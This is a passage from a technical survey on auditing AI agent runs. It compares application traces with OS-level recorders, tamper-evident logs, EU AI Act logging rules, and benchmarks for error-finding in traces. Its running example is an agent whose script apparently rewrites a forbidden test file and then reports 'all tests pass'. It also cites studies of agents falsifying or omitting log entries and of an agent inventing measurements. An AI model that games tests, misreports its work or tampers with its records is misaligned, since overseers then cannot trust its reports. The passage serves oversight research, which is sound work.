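| ExecWeave | Yes, most closely on Linux | Its own collectors | Optional rule that requires a single candidate |

"Not documented" means that the sources Wong and Chen consulted don't describe independent collection of processes, files and connections as a built-in feature. The platform may still be able to store such data. For example, a team could convert the lines of a system record into spans and send them to Langfuse, which would display them like any others. An undocumented feature may also exist. The comparison comes from the developers of one of the systems in it, but the entries for commercial products match those products' purpose, which is to record what an application reports.

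### Remote tools and hosted models

An operating-system record covers only the machine it is made on. In the earlier example, an agent closed a support ticket through another team's MCP server. A record from the agent's machine would show a connection to that server at about 3.1 seconds, but not the database change. AgentSight might add the text of the request and the reply, if it could read them unencrypted, but the reply is only the server's report of what it did. Verifying the change independently would require a record from the server's machine or from the database, which the owner may not share.

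With a hosted model, a customer can likewise record the connection to the provider but not the processes on the provider's computers. When a provider runs a tool itself, as Anthropic does with web search, no process for it starts on the customer's machine. If the whole agent runs on a vendor's servers, the customer cannot observe the kernel it runs on and depends on the vendor's trace. Wong and Chen accept that any local observer has this limit unless the remote side supplies its own records.

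Connections from the agent's own machine can also be hard to interpret. In an example by Bühler and colleagues, a malicious script opens the user's private key and then connects to an unfamiliar server. These events are good grounds for suspicion, but they don't strictly prove that the key left the machine, because the record lists the file and the destination, not the data sent. A program that reads a configuration file and then checks for updates leaves a similar pattern.

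### Could spans contain the missing facts?

Some might object that this doesn't require a second kind of record, because OpenTelemetry lets developers attach any attribute to any span. They could add the changed files, child processes and connections to their existing trace. Wong and Chen agree that a sufficiently instrumented application could put almost any fact in a span.

The objection is right for the invented run. The shell wrapper described earlier, which compares the repository before and after each command, would have recorded the test file in the trace with no administrator rights and little extra time. A team that mainly worries about unexpected file changes in one repository could reasonably use only the wrapper.

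This approach catches only the kinds of effect that somebody anticipated. A wrapper that compares files misses an upload, a new cron entry, or a change outside the directory it checks. An operating-system recorder covers these without anyone predicting them, because it records requests to the kernel whatever their purpose.

Wong and Chen's own reply is that a trace is not independent of the application it describes. A span about a file shows only that the application reported a change to the file. If the instrumentation has a bug, or if the agent can influence the code that writes the span, the trace won't reveal it. Converting system events to OpenTelemetry's format and storing them in the same backend as application spans doesn't cause this problem, as long as each entry states whether it came from the application or the operating system. A developer looking for a slow step can rely on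 the application's reports, but an investigator who suspects that the agent did something it didn't report needs an independent record.

The two kinds of record would be easier to join if they shared an identifier. Claude Code already passes the trace identifier to the shell commands it runs. Child processes normally inherit this value if it is in their parent's environment, the set of named values a program receives when it starts. A recorder that logged it for each new process could connect the repair script, its child and the rewritten file to the trace without comparing names or times. If a program started its children with an empty environment, the recorder would have to use the chain of parent processes instead. Wong and Chen also suggest replacing their matching rule with shared identifiers where available, but agents, tools and gateways would all have to pass them on.

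## Whether the record can be altered, and how long it must be kept

Software teams mostly use tracing to debug their own programs, so the tools do little to protect a trace from the people who store it. Nothing in a span proves who wrote it, and an administrator of the backend database could edit a stored span without leaving any sign. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, point out that observability platforms assume one party both produces and reads the data. That assumption is fine for finding a slow query, but not if a customer disputes what an agent did and the company that ran the agent holds the only record.

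A record can mislead because someone edited or deleted an entry after the software wrote it, because the software wrote a false entry, or because it never wrote the entry. The usual protections for logs deal with later changes and do much less about entries that were false or missing from the start.

### A hash chain with three records

In a hash chain, each record's hash covers both the record and the hash of the record before it:

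*h*ᵢ = H(recordᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the developer of the invented run had added the wrapper that lists changed files, and that the log was a hash chain. With made-up hashes of four characters (real ones are much longer), it might look like this:

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First shell call; files changed: none | `0000` | `a41c` |
| 2 | Second shell call; files changed: `src/dates.py`, `tests/test_dates.py` | `a41c` | `7e90` |
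| 3 | Closing message: "Fixed the date parser; all tests pass." | `7e90` | `c25b` |

A month later, someone removes `tests/test_dates.py` from record 2. An auditor who recomputes the hashes still gets `a41c` for record 1, but gets `19d3` for record 2 instead of `7e90`. Changing the stored hash to `19d3` would only move the mismatch to record 3, which still contains `7e90`. Deleting record 2 would leave record 3 pointing to a record that no longer exists.

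The last record is less well protected, because no later record contains its hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted records at ten positions in a log of 10,000, and the hash chain alone revealed the change at every position except the last.

A chain also shows only that a log is consistent with itself. Someone who replaced the entire log could build a new chain that also verifies, so another party needs to keep a copy of the latest hash, known as an anchor. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorizes agents' tool calls from a separate machine, lets operators copy the latest hash to outside storage for this reason. In the example, the user would only have to keep `c25b`.

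Neither the chain nor the anchor helps if a record was wrong from the start. If a bug in the wrapper had left the test file out of record 2, the hashes would cover the incomplete record and every check would pass. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the coding agent aider by adding a hash chain to aider's own record, then making aider falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

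### Signatures, write-once storage and separate permissions

A signer uses a private key to compute a digital signature for a record, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. According to *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a valid signature shows that a particular signer produced exactly this record, but not that the record is true or includes every relevant fact. Signing also does not stop anyone from deleting a record.

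A signature is also weak evidence if the agent can use the key. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) therefore signs records of tool calls in a separate process between the agent's software and its MCP servers. That process removes the signing keys from the environment of each server it starts, so a compromised server can't sign false records.

Write-once storage prevents stored files from being changed or deleted, whereas a hash chain only reveals later edits. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. But the storage does not check whether entries are true, so it preserves false ones too.

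A simpler protection is to keep the log where the agent has no permission to edit it. A coding agent with a shell can often change any file that its user can, including logs on the same machine. Sending each entry immediately to another machine, through an account that can only add entries, removes this risk. ExecWeave can save a manifest for checking whether its files have changed, but Wong and Chen warn that this doesn't resist an adversary if the manifest and the evidence are in the same writable place. The manifest can still catch accidental damage.

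The same problem arises between organizations. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that if a company keeps an append-only log on its own systems, outsiders still have to trust the company.

| Protection | Later edit or deletion | False entry | Missing entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Reveals it, except at the end of the log or if someone replaces the whole log | No | No |
| Hash chain with an anchor held by another party | Reveals it for entries up to the anchor | No | No |
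| Signature | Reveals edits but not deletions | Identifies the signer only | No |
| Write-once storage | Prevents it | No | No |
| Log outside the agent's permissions | Prevents changes by the agent | Only if a separate program also writes the entries | Only if a separate program also writes the entries |
| Second record from an independent program | Reveals it by comparison | Reveals it by comparison | Reveals it if the second record covers the event |

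### Why a missing entry takes a second record

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives the example of a firm that claims a person approved every external email its agent sent in March. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained and passes verification, but it lists three emails with attachments, while the firm's mail gateway lists four.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent's log alone could never have supported the claim that every email was approved. The log would be identical whether the agent sent only three approved emails in March or also sent a fourth, unapproved email that the log omitted. Any rule that reads only the log must therefore give the same verdict in both cases. "Every email was approved" would be wrong in the second case, and "some email was not approved" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable", which Nian and colleagues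 write as ⊥. Signatures don't help, because they would be valid in both cases.

Disproving the claim is easier, because one unapproved email from the agent is enough, provided that the record of approvals is complete. But the fourth email in the gateway's list doesn't disprove it, because a person might have sent that email from the same account. Zhao and colleagues invented the case as a teaching example and did not test the method on real audits.

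Dai and colleagues tested a second record, a ledger that the agent frameworks could not edit. Their sandbox used it to log the messages between each framework and its model, the processes that started and the files that changed. A script then compared the ledger with the framework's own record. Anything found only in the ledger was an omission from the framework's record, and anything found only in the framework's record was an addition or a change.

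The researchers fixed the comparison rules before one set of 84 runs began. The script found 64 of the 66 alterations they had made to copies of the records, and it raised no false alarms about added or changed text in the originals. In an earlier set, it found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records when it used only the exceptions the researchers had listed beforehand. That number fell to one only after they added exceptions based on those same records. The 84 runs are therefore the better guide, although they cover only three frameworks and tasks of at most seven minutes.

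The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had introduced on purpose. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejects any reply in which the model requests several tools at once, and it saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, records from 19 of 28 runs lacked tool calls that the model had made. Those records contained nothing false, and each appeared complete.

Few developers have such a second record. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it. A language model made these judgments from the source code, and a model from another vendor agreed on 15 of the 16.

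A ledger shifts the trust to whoever runs the sandbox. The researchers could check 708 model calls in the ledger against copies stored by the model provider, and all of them matched exactly. Customers can't change those copies, but the copies don't record processes or files.

### Recent designs and their cost

The underlying methods are decades old. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces linked hashes to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, and notes that Certificate Transparency, a public log of websites' security certificates, later used a related structure across the internet. *NovaFabric* applies these methods to agents by signing the complete record of a session and adding a timestamp from a trusted outside service.

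Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder writes one event per agent action, recording the proposed action, any policy check or human approval, what ran and what changed. It links the events in a hash chain and groups every 100 into a Merkle tree, which hashes the events in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. An auditor can check an event against that final hash using about seven others, without seeing the other 99 events. The system publishes a hash covering each group on a public blockchain, where the operator can't alter it.

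The measured costs are small:

| Measure | Plain log | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per event | 20 microseconds | 48 microseconds |
| Storage per event | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |
| Publishing 100,000 events in groups of 100 | none | about $2.30 |

The price is for a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum; publishing directly on Ethereum would cost about $6,885. Most of the workload was synthetic, and the prices depend on fees that change. Still, the earlier storage example, with 10,000 runs a month and 200 operations per run, would add about 1 GB and $46 a month. Grouping events by 100 also means that, at one event per second, the newest events could wait 100 seconds before their hash is published.

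Overhead is therefore a weak reason not to protect a log from later edits. Ensuring that the log is complete is harder, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly list it as a non-goal, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no event to protect.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) instead has the service that receives an agent's call issue a signed receipt. In the support-ticket example, the MCP server's owner would confirm the change to the ticket, and the agent's software couldn't forge the confirmation. However, if there are no receipts, the agent may have done nothing or may have used only services that don't issue them. The repair script in the invented run called no service, so it would produce no receipt.

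### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logs from high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* gives the text: these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Logging must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
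- monitoring by the provider after the system is on the market
- monitoring of the system's operation by the deployer, the organization that uses it.

Article 12 lists the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, Article 12 states the purposes of logging but doesn't list fields.

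Other articles cover keeping and sharing the logs:

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| 21 | Provider | Give national authorities access to the logs on request |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system and keep logs |

Other EU or national law can change the six-month minimum for keeping logs, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19*. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) adds that financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. The summary of Article 26 comes from *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026).

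These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on July 27 postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from August 2, 2028, for systems built into regulated products.

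These rules probably wouldn't cover most coding agents, including the one in the invented run. They may well cover an agent that ranks job applicants, although *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that working in a listed field doesn't by itself make a system high-risk.

Six months of traces is affordable to store. At the volumes estimated earlier, it takes 12 GB without text, 36 GB with each message stored once, or 1,200 GB with the full prompt on every model call. Deletion is a harder problem, because data-protection law may require a company to delete personal data, and deleting a record breaks a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* computes its chain over hashes of the content, so an operator can erase the content and still verify the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a similar method but don't claim that it satisfies European privacy law. Someone might also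 easily recover a short text, such as a name, by guessing it and checking the guess against the remaining hash.

### Standards in preparation

The international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, and its European version are both close to completion. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes the standard as providing common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. The international version reached the final-draft stage in 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists June 2027 as the publication date for the European version, about six months before the first deadline.

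The European draft, prEN 18229-1, is more closely tied to the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers choosing which events to log, storing and retaining logs, and protecting them. An annex relates the standard to the Act's requirements. The draft was still awaiting approval in late September 2026, according to Zhao and colleagues. VDE, a German standards and technology association, says that the EU intends to harmonize it under the Act, which would make it a recognized way to show compliance.

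A third draft, on identity management for agents, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It requires tamper-evident audit records, though it creates no legal duty. Zhao and colleagues note that its minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not the arguments that determine the action's effect, such as an email's recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum without showing where an agent sent a document.

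### Would a typical trace meet the text?

A typical trace would probably meet Article 12 only in part. No authority has had to decide this, because the duties don't apply yet. The article's first paragraph requires automatic recording of events, which a trace provides, and *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* accepts that even a bare log may satisfy part of the duty.

Whether a trace serves the three purposes depends on what it records. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, suggests that a log of model calls can serve all three, for instance by helping to identify inputs that cause unwanted behavior. This requires the log to include the inputs, which OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out by default.

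If an agent ranking job applicants runs a script that reads their dates of birth, the event seems relevant to the first purpose, because age discrimination is a risk to fundamental rights. A default trace would contain a shell call and its duration, and a trace with text might contain only the script's name. A provider could argue that Article 12 asks only for traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" and that file access is too much detail. That defense seems weak for a recruitment system, though the wording does not rule it out.

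Common sampling and retention settings could also cause problems. A provider that kept traces for only 10% of runs could not show an authority how the agent ranked most applicants. A backend that deleted traces after 30 days would not meet the six-month minimum.

Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection, so the lack of a hash chain probably wouldn't matter. But the European standard's section on log protection may change what auditors expect.

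*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that no single log captures a decision that several agents made together. Article 19 covers only the logs under a provider's control. If a recruitment agent sends applications to another company's agent for scoring, the recruitment agent's provider could keep all its own logs and still be unable to work out why an applicant was rejected.

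## How well people and models can check a trace

Even a complete, unaltered trace is useful only if a reader can tell from it where a run went wrong or whether the agent's claims are true. Researchers have mostly tested error-finding, by collecting traces in which experts have marked the mistakes and counting how many of those marks a model reproduces. Two collections from 2025, TRAIL and Who&When, established this method.

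### TRAIL: errors marked span by span

Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, collected 148 OpenTelemetry traces of agents working on two existing benchmarks. A research agent with a web-search sub-agent answered questions from GAIA, which usually take several lookups. A coding agent worked on SWE-bench, whose tasks come from real GitHub issues. The team gave the coding agent extra rules, such as limits on how much it could print, to provoke mistakes. Of the 1,987 spans in the traces, 575 have at least one error.

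Four annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging read the model calls and tool calls in order. For each of the 841 errors they found, they recorded the span, the evidence, the severity and one of more than 20 categories. In one error, a model printed a whole output although its instructions allowed only 500 characters. In another, the agent announced that it would call its search agent, but the code it wrote only printed the search request. A reader can find both errors by comparing passages within the trace. The annotators didn't check anything outside the trace, such as web pages, because they didn't expect the models they tested to do so.

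Each model received a whole trace and had to list its errors. Joint accuracy, the strictest measure, counts an error only if its span and category both match an annotator's. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the eight models, scoring 18.3% on the GAIA traces and 5.0% on the SWE-bench traces. Three models couldn't take in the SWE-bench traces, which averaged about 617,000 tokens for 33 spans, or nearly 19,000 tokens per span. Much of that is probably text repeated from one prompt to the next.

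### Who&When: the step that caused a failure

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, asked which agent caused a run to fail and at which step. Their data set, Who&When, has 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, whose runs have at most ten steps. Researchers built the other, Magentic-One, by hand, and its logs have up to 130 steps.

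Zhang and colleagues define the cause by asking what would have happened otherwise. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if the run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ′ be the same run with agent *i*'s mistake at step *t* corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from the correction. The mistake is decisive if

*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0.

If correcting any one of several mistakes would have made the run succeed, the earliest is labeled. Suppose a search agent looks up the wrong year at step 3 and a checking agent overlooks this at step 6. If correcting either one would have been enough, the label is step 3. Three experts assigned the labels by reading the logs, without rerunning the agents, so each label depends on their judgment of whether a corrected run would have succeeded.

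The researchers then had GPT-4o read the logs in several ways. It named the right agent most often, in 53.5% of cases on average, when it read the whole log at once. It named the right step most often, in 14.2% of cases, when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it noticed. When it read the whole log at once, it found the right step less often than random guessing would have. On the longest logs, every method's accuracy at finding the step was close to zero.

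In a later test with the hand-built system's logs, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of cases but the right step in only 6.9%. The model can name the right agent by luck, so an investigator who accepted that answer would usually have the wrong explanation for the failure.

Mistakes about single runs matter less when a developer looks at many runs. Across all of Magentic-One's logs, GPT-4o and the experts agreed on which agent caused failures most often, whichever method GPT-4o used to read the logs. A developer can use this result to decide which agent to improve first, but not to establish what happened in a particular run.

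### What the work demanded of people

Experts took about half an hour to annotate a trace. TRAIL's annotators spent 30 minutes on a GAIA trace and 40 on a SWE-bench trace. Four rounds of checking, at about 20 minutes each, raised the totals to roughly 110 and 120 minutes. The experts who labeled Who&When spent 84.3 hours on 184 logs, or about 27 minutes per log. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion. They also needed evidence from outside the logs. For example, if an agent had failed to find something on a website, they had to visit the site to learn whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

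TRAIL's annotators seem to have agreed with one another more than this suggests. Reviewers of 63 of the traces changed the labels on only about 5.5% of the spans. But the reviewers appear to have started from the existing labels, and people are more likely to accept a label they can see than to arrive at it themselves, so the figure probably overstates how often two people working separately would agree. The labels reviewers changed most often included those for the model's unsupported statements.

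These people were trained and their task was to look for errors, so the figures don't show how much a trace helps an ordinary developer. Researchers could measure that by giving two groups the same planted fault, one with the trace and the other with only the closing message and the changed files, and comparing how often and how fast each group finds it. Wong and Chen did not measure this benefit for ExecWeave, but they cite graph-drawing experiments in which keeping the layout stable while a graph changed helped people with some tasks but not others. The observability platforms' views may also help with only some tasks.

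Nobody could read every run, however they are displayed. At 30 minutes each, the 10,000 monthly runs in the earlier storage example would take 5,000 hours, or full-time work for about 31 people. At the $12.66 per trace that TRAIL's annotators earned, reading them all would cost $126,600 a month, more than eight times the estimated cost of the model calls. The real cost would be higher, because the runs in that example are longer, at 200 spans each. People can read a sample, or runs selected by some other method.

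### Results with 2026 models

Newer models have not made it much easier to find errors in a whole TRAIL trace. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, repeated the test in the spring of 2026:

| Model, reading the whole trace at once | Joint accuracy, GAIA | Joint accuracy, SWE-bench | SWE-bench traces too long to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 1.4% | 22.6% |
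| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.7% | 0.3% | 25.8% |

None of the three matched the best score from 2025. They had become better at naming the kinds of error in a trace but still attached them to the wrong spans. That makes the answers hard to use, because a person confirming an error needs to know where to look.

Models have improved more on Who&When. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested Anthropic's Opus 5. In the table, the GPT-4o rows and the random baseline come from Zhang and colleagues, and no reader had the correct answer to the original task:

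| Reader | Agent, algorithm-built systems | Step, algorithm-built systems | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Opus 5, whole log | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| Opus 5, one step at a time | 54.4% | 42.4% | 58.6% | 25.9% |
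| Opus 5, navigating a graph of the log | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

A strong current model misses the decisive step about half the time in logs of ten steps or fewer, and about three-quarters of the time in longer ones. Near misses are common. With the graph, Opus 5 came within three steps of the label in 84% of the short logs, though that is a loose standard for logs of at most ten steps. The hand-built system contributed only 58 logs, so scores of 22.4% and 29.3% represent 13 and 17 right answers.

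*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark, reports similar results. The methods it tested included judges based on eleven language models. On the 126 logs from the algorithm-built systems, the best method identified the decisive step 45.2% of the time, compared with 11.9% for random choice.

### The same model with a different view of the trace

The way software presents a trace can matter more than the choice of model. Madvil and colleagues at Deepchecks built a grader that assesses each model call and tool call separately, with some context from neighboring spans, instead of giving a model the whole trace to search. GPT-5.4 scores each model call on questions such as whether the output followed the instructions and whether the reasoning was sound, and each tool call on whether it achieved its purpose. It gives each answer a score from 1 to 5 with a short explanation,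 and a span fails if a score is below a set threshold. Other questions cover the agent's work as a whole, such as whether it kept repeating the same call.

With this method, GPT-5.4 reached a joint accuracy of 61.6% on the GAIA traces and 63.8% on the SWE-bench traces, compared with 14.6% and 1.4% when it read each trace in one piece. One likely reason is that language models make poor use of information in the middle of a long text, as Wang and colleagues describe in their survey, and grading one span at a time keeps each text short.

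Deepchecks has a commercial interest in this result. The comparison also isn't quite like for like, because a further model call translated the grader's findings into TRAIL's categories. Accuracy, as Madvil and colleagues define it, is the share of reported errors that match an annotator's, so it doesn't measure how many errors the grader missed. Someone who wants to confirm that a run was clean needs that number at least as much.

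Bakish and colleagues merged consecutive steps by the same agent into one block, without adding any information. This raised step-level accuracy from 20.6% to 48.4% for Anthropic's older Sonnet 4 and from 19.8% to 45.2% for DeepSeek's V3.2. For Opus 5 it rose only from 46.4% to 48.8%, or three more logs out of 125. The newer model could apparently already work out the structure from the raw log, so tuning a trace format for one model may not help with the next.

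### What the scores depend on

All these scores measure agreement with labels, and the labels have faults. Madvil and colleagues found a TRAIL trace in which a model called a scrolling tool with invalid arguments several times in a row. The annotators assigned the error to the tool's span for two of the calls and to the model's span for later ones, although the cause was the same each time. A grader that consistently chose the model's span would lose credit for errors it had found. Some categories also overlap. For example, the annotators marked one skipped search as both a deviation from the goal and a failure to follow instructions.

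Another difficulty is that Who&When requires a single decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that several studies argue a single labeled step is often the wrong kind of answer, because a failure can have more than one cause. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When's successor have several acceptable answers.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* also accounts for where in a run the labels fall. It reports scores as the gain over a baseline that uses position alone. If 40% of the decisive steps in a data set were the first step, a program that always answered "step 1" would score 40% without reading anything, and a model that scored 46% would have added only six points. Zhao and colleagues found a similar shortcut in their own data on agents' permissions. In one of six sources, the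 permission that a task needed always came first in the list, so a rule that looked only at the order found all 510 unnecessary permissions without any false alarms.

Who&When Pro, the successor to Who&When, uses deliberately created failures, so their causes are known. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed. But inserted errors can be easier to recognize than natural ones. When Zhao and colleagues planted faults by altering the recorded links between steps, the alteration left a mark that a simple rule detected every time, so detection required no understanding of the fault. They used these data only to study mechanisms, not as evidence.

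A low score can come from an incomplete record as well as a weak method, and Zhao and colleagues point out that the two can't be told apart from the score alone. Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received, so the evidence may be missing in some cases. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* mentions later benchmarks in which access to the full record changed the answers. If a team records traces without text and its grader misses errors, a better model may not help.

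Who&When contains only failed runs, so its readers already know that something went wrong, unlike readers of ordinary traces. CatchBench includes a harder test, in which a method has to rank runs by how likely they are to have failed. The score is the chance that a failed run ranks above a successful one, so guessing gives about 0.5. The best methods scored 0.85 on runs by coding agents, but only 0.67 on tau-bench, where agents use tools while they talk to a user. Part of the result for coding agents may reflect the size of the runs. Information about how the steps depended on one another seemed to raise a detector's score by 0.147, but the gain disappeared when the researchers controlled for size more flexibly.

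### Automatic graders in use

Observability platforms let teams run a grader on every trace. A grader that is usually right about single spans can still be unreliable about whole runs. By default, the grader that Madvil and colleagues built fails a run if any span in it fails. Suppose it wrongly fails 2% of faultless spans. A faultless run of *n* spans then fails with probability

1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is 49% for 33 spans and 98% for 200. Madvil and colleagues recognize that a small formatting slip shouldn't condemn a long run, and teams can change the rule, for example so that a run fails only if a certain share of its spans do. That quiets the alarms, but it would also pass a run with 199 harmless steps and one that deleted a customer's data.

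A grader's flags are less reliable when the problem is rare. In the earlier example, ten of 10,000 monthly runs broke a user's rule. Suppose a very good grader catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. It flags about 109 runs, of which nine, or 8%, are real breaches. A person could read all 109 in about 55 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for all 10,000, but would miss the tenth breach. The grader is therefore useful for choosing which runs to read, but a person still has to read them to find the real breaches.

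A team needs to know how often its grader errs to calculate its own figures. The tracing tool by Seyedghorban and colleagues can help measure this by inserting faults into a live run, such as dropping or shortening a message between agents, or making a tool time out or return garbled output. The team could run the same tasks with and without faults, then count how many faults the grader finds and how often it objects to an unaltered run. The tool labels each altered span, and the team would have to remove these labels first so the grader couldn't use them to find the faults. Results on these crude faults would overstate how well the grader finds subtler ones, such as a script that does more than its name suggests.

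The team should also avoid checking a grader against labels that the same model wrote. In CatchBench's data on permissions, some permissions were labeled unnecessary only when two models agreed. Either of those models, when tested as a grader, found every such case because its own judgment had helped define them. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared their rules with a model that had taken no part in the labeling.

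### Summaries that point back to spans

A model can also summarize a trace for a person in a few sentences. The summary can be false, just as the agent's closing message can. A summary by a second model is at least independent of the agent, but a reader can't tell from the summary alone whether it is accurate.

Madvil and colleagues published a trace with comments from their grader that shows how a grader's explanation can mislead. An agent had to take two measurements from a YouTube video, but it didn't find them and invented numbers instead. The part of the grader that assessed the whole run called the answer fabricated. The part that assessed the final model call gave a low score, 2 out of 5, but wrote that the response "correctly represents" the measurements. Anyone who read only that explanation would think the numbers were confirmed, although the tool calls in the trace show that no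 tool had returned them.

The graph that Bakish and colleagues used with Opus 5 is a summary designed to be followed back in this way. A model divides the log into blocks and writes what the agent received and produced in each one. Every block lists the numbers of the log steps it describes. The model connects two blocks only if the later one reused something from the earlier one, and it notes what was passed on and what went wrong as a result. A second model then compares the blocks with the log steps they cite, and a third corrects any that don't match, for at most three rounds.

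The reading model starts from a suspicious block and works backwards along the connections. It is told to move the blame to an earlier block only if the original log confirms the connection. Opus 5 found the right step in 50.4% of cases when it received the same kind of graph and the log in a single prompt, and in 55.2% when it could move through the graph and look up log steps as needed. The difference is six logs out of 125, so it is at best weak evidence that using the log this way helps. The builders also told the model to leave out doubtful connections, since a false one can mislead the reader.

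The same principle applies to summaries for people. Here are two possible summaries of the invented run:

1. The agent repaired the date handling and confirmed that all tests pass.
2. The agent ran `./scripts/repair_dates.sh` (span 5, arguments). The script printed "12 passed, 0 failed" (span 5, result). No span records which files the script changed.

In the version with references, a reader can check each of the first two sentences in seconds, whereas they can only believe or doubt the version without references. The version with references also leaves out the word "repaired" because no span supports it.

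Citing a span for every sentence protects a summary against false statements, but the summary can still leave out an important command. When a list has to be complete, such as every refund an agent issued, a database query over the tool spans is safer than a model's summary because it returns every matching span the backend holds.

### Checking "all tests pass"

The agent in the invented run ended with the message "Fixed the date parser; all tests pass." The user had also told it not to change the test file. To check the message against the trace, the user has to establish three things.

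With text off, the user can establish none of them, because a shell span without an error doesn't show that the tests passed.

With text capture on, the trace supports "all tests pass" fairly well. The second shell call returned "12 passed, 0 failed". That total is worth comparing with the first test run, in case the script removed or skipped any tests. A script also printed that line, and a script can print anything. The operating-system record would help here because it shows a `pytest` process that ran for about 20 seconds and exited with code 0.

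An agent may report "Fixed the date parser" when the trace shows only a script whose name suggests a fix and a test that used to fail and now passes. The agent could have produced this evidence by repairing the parser or by weakening the test.

| Statement | Evidence in the trace with text on | Result | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests pass | Printed output of the second shell call | Supported, for the tests that ran | Running the whole suite again |
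| The agent fixed the date parser | The script's name and the passing test | Undecidable | Running the original test file against the new source code |
| The agent left the test file alone | None | Undecidable | The list of changed files, or the operating-system record |

An automatic grader would probably pass this run because each span looks normal on its own. The model chose a relevant script, the script finished, and the closing message matches its output. A grader that worked backwards from the closing message would do better if it noticed that the claim depends on a script whose contents nobody displayed. The run would not appear in a collection of failed runs like Who&When, because it passed its own tests.

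The user can check the agent's work without any of these readers. `git status` lists `tests/test_dates.py` among the changed files, so the agent broke the rule. The user then restores the old version of that file and runs it against the new source code. If the date test passes, the parser is fixed and the agent's message was true, though it left out the change to the test file. If the test fails, the script had changed the test to expect the buggy output.
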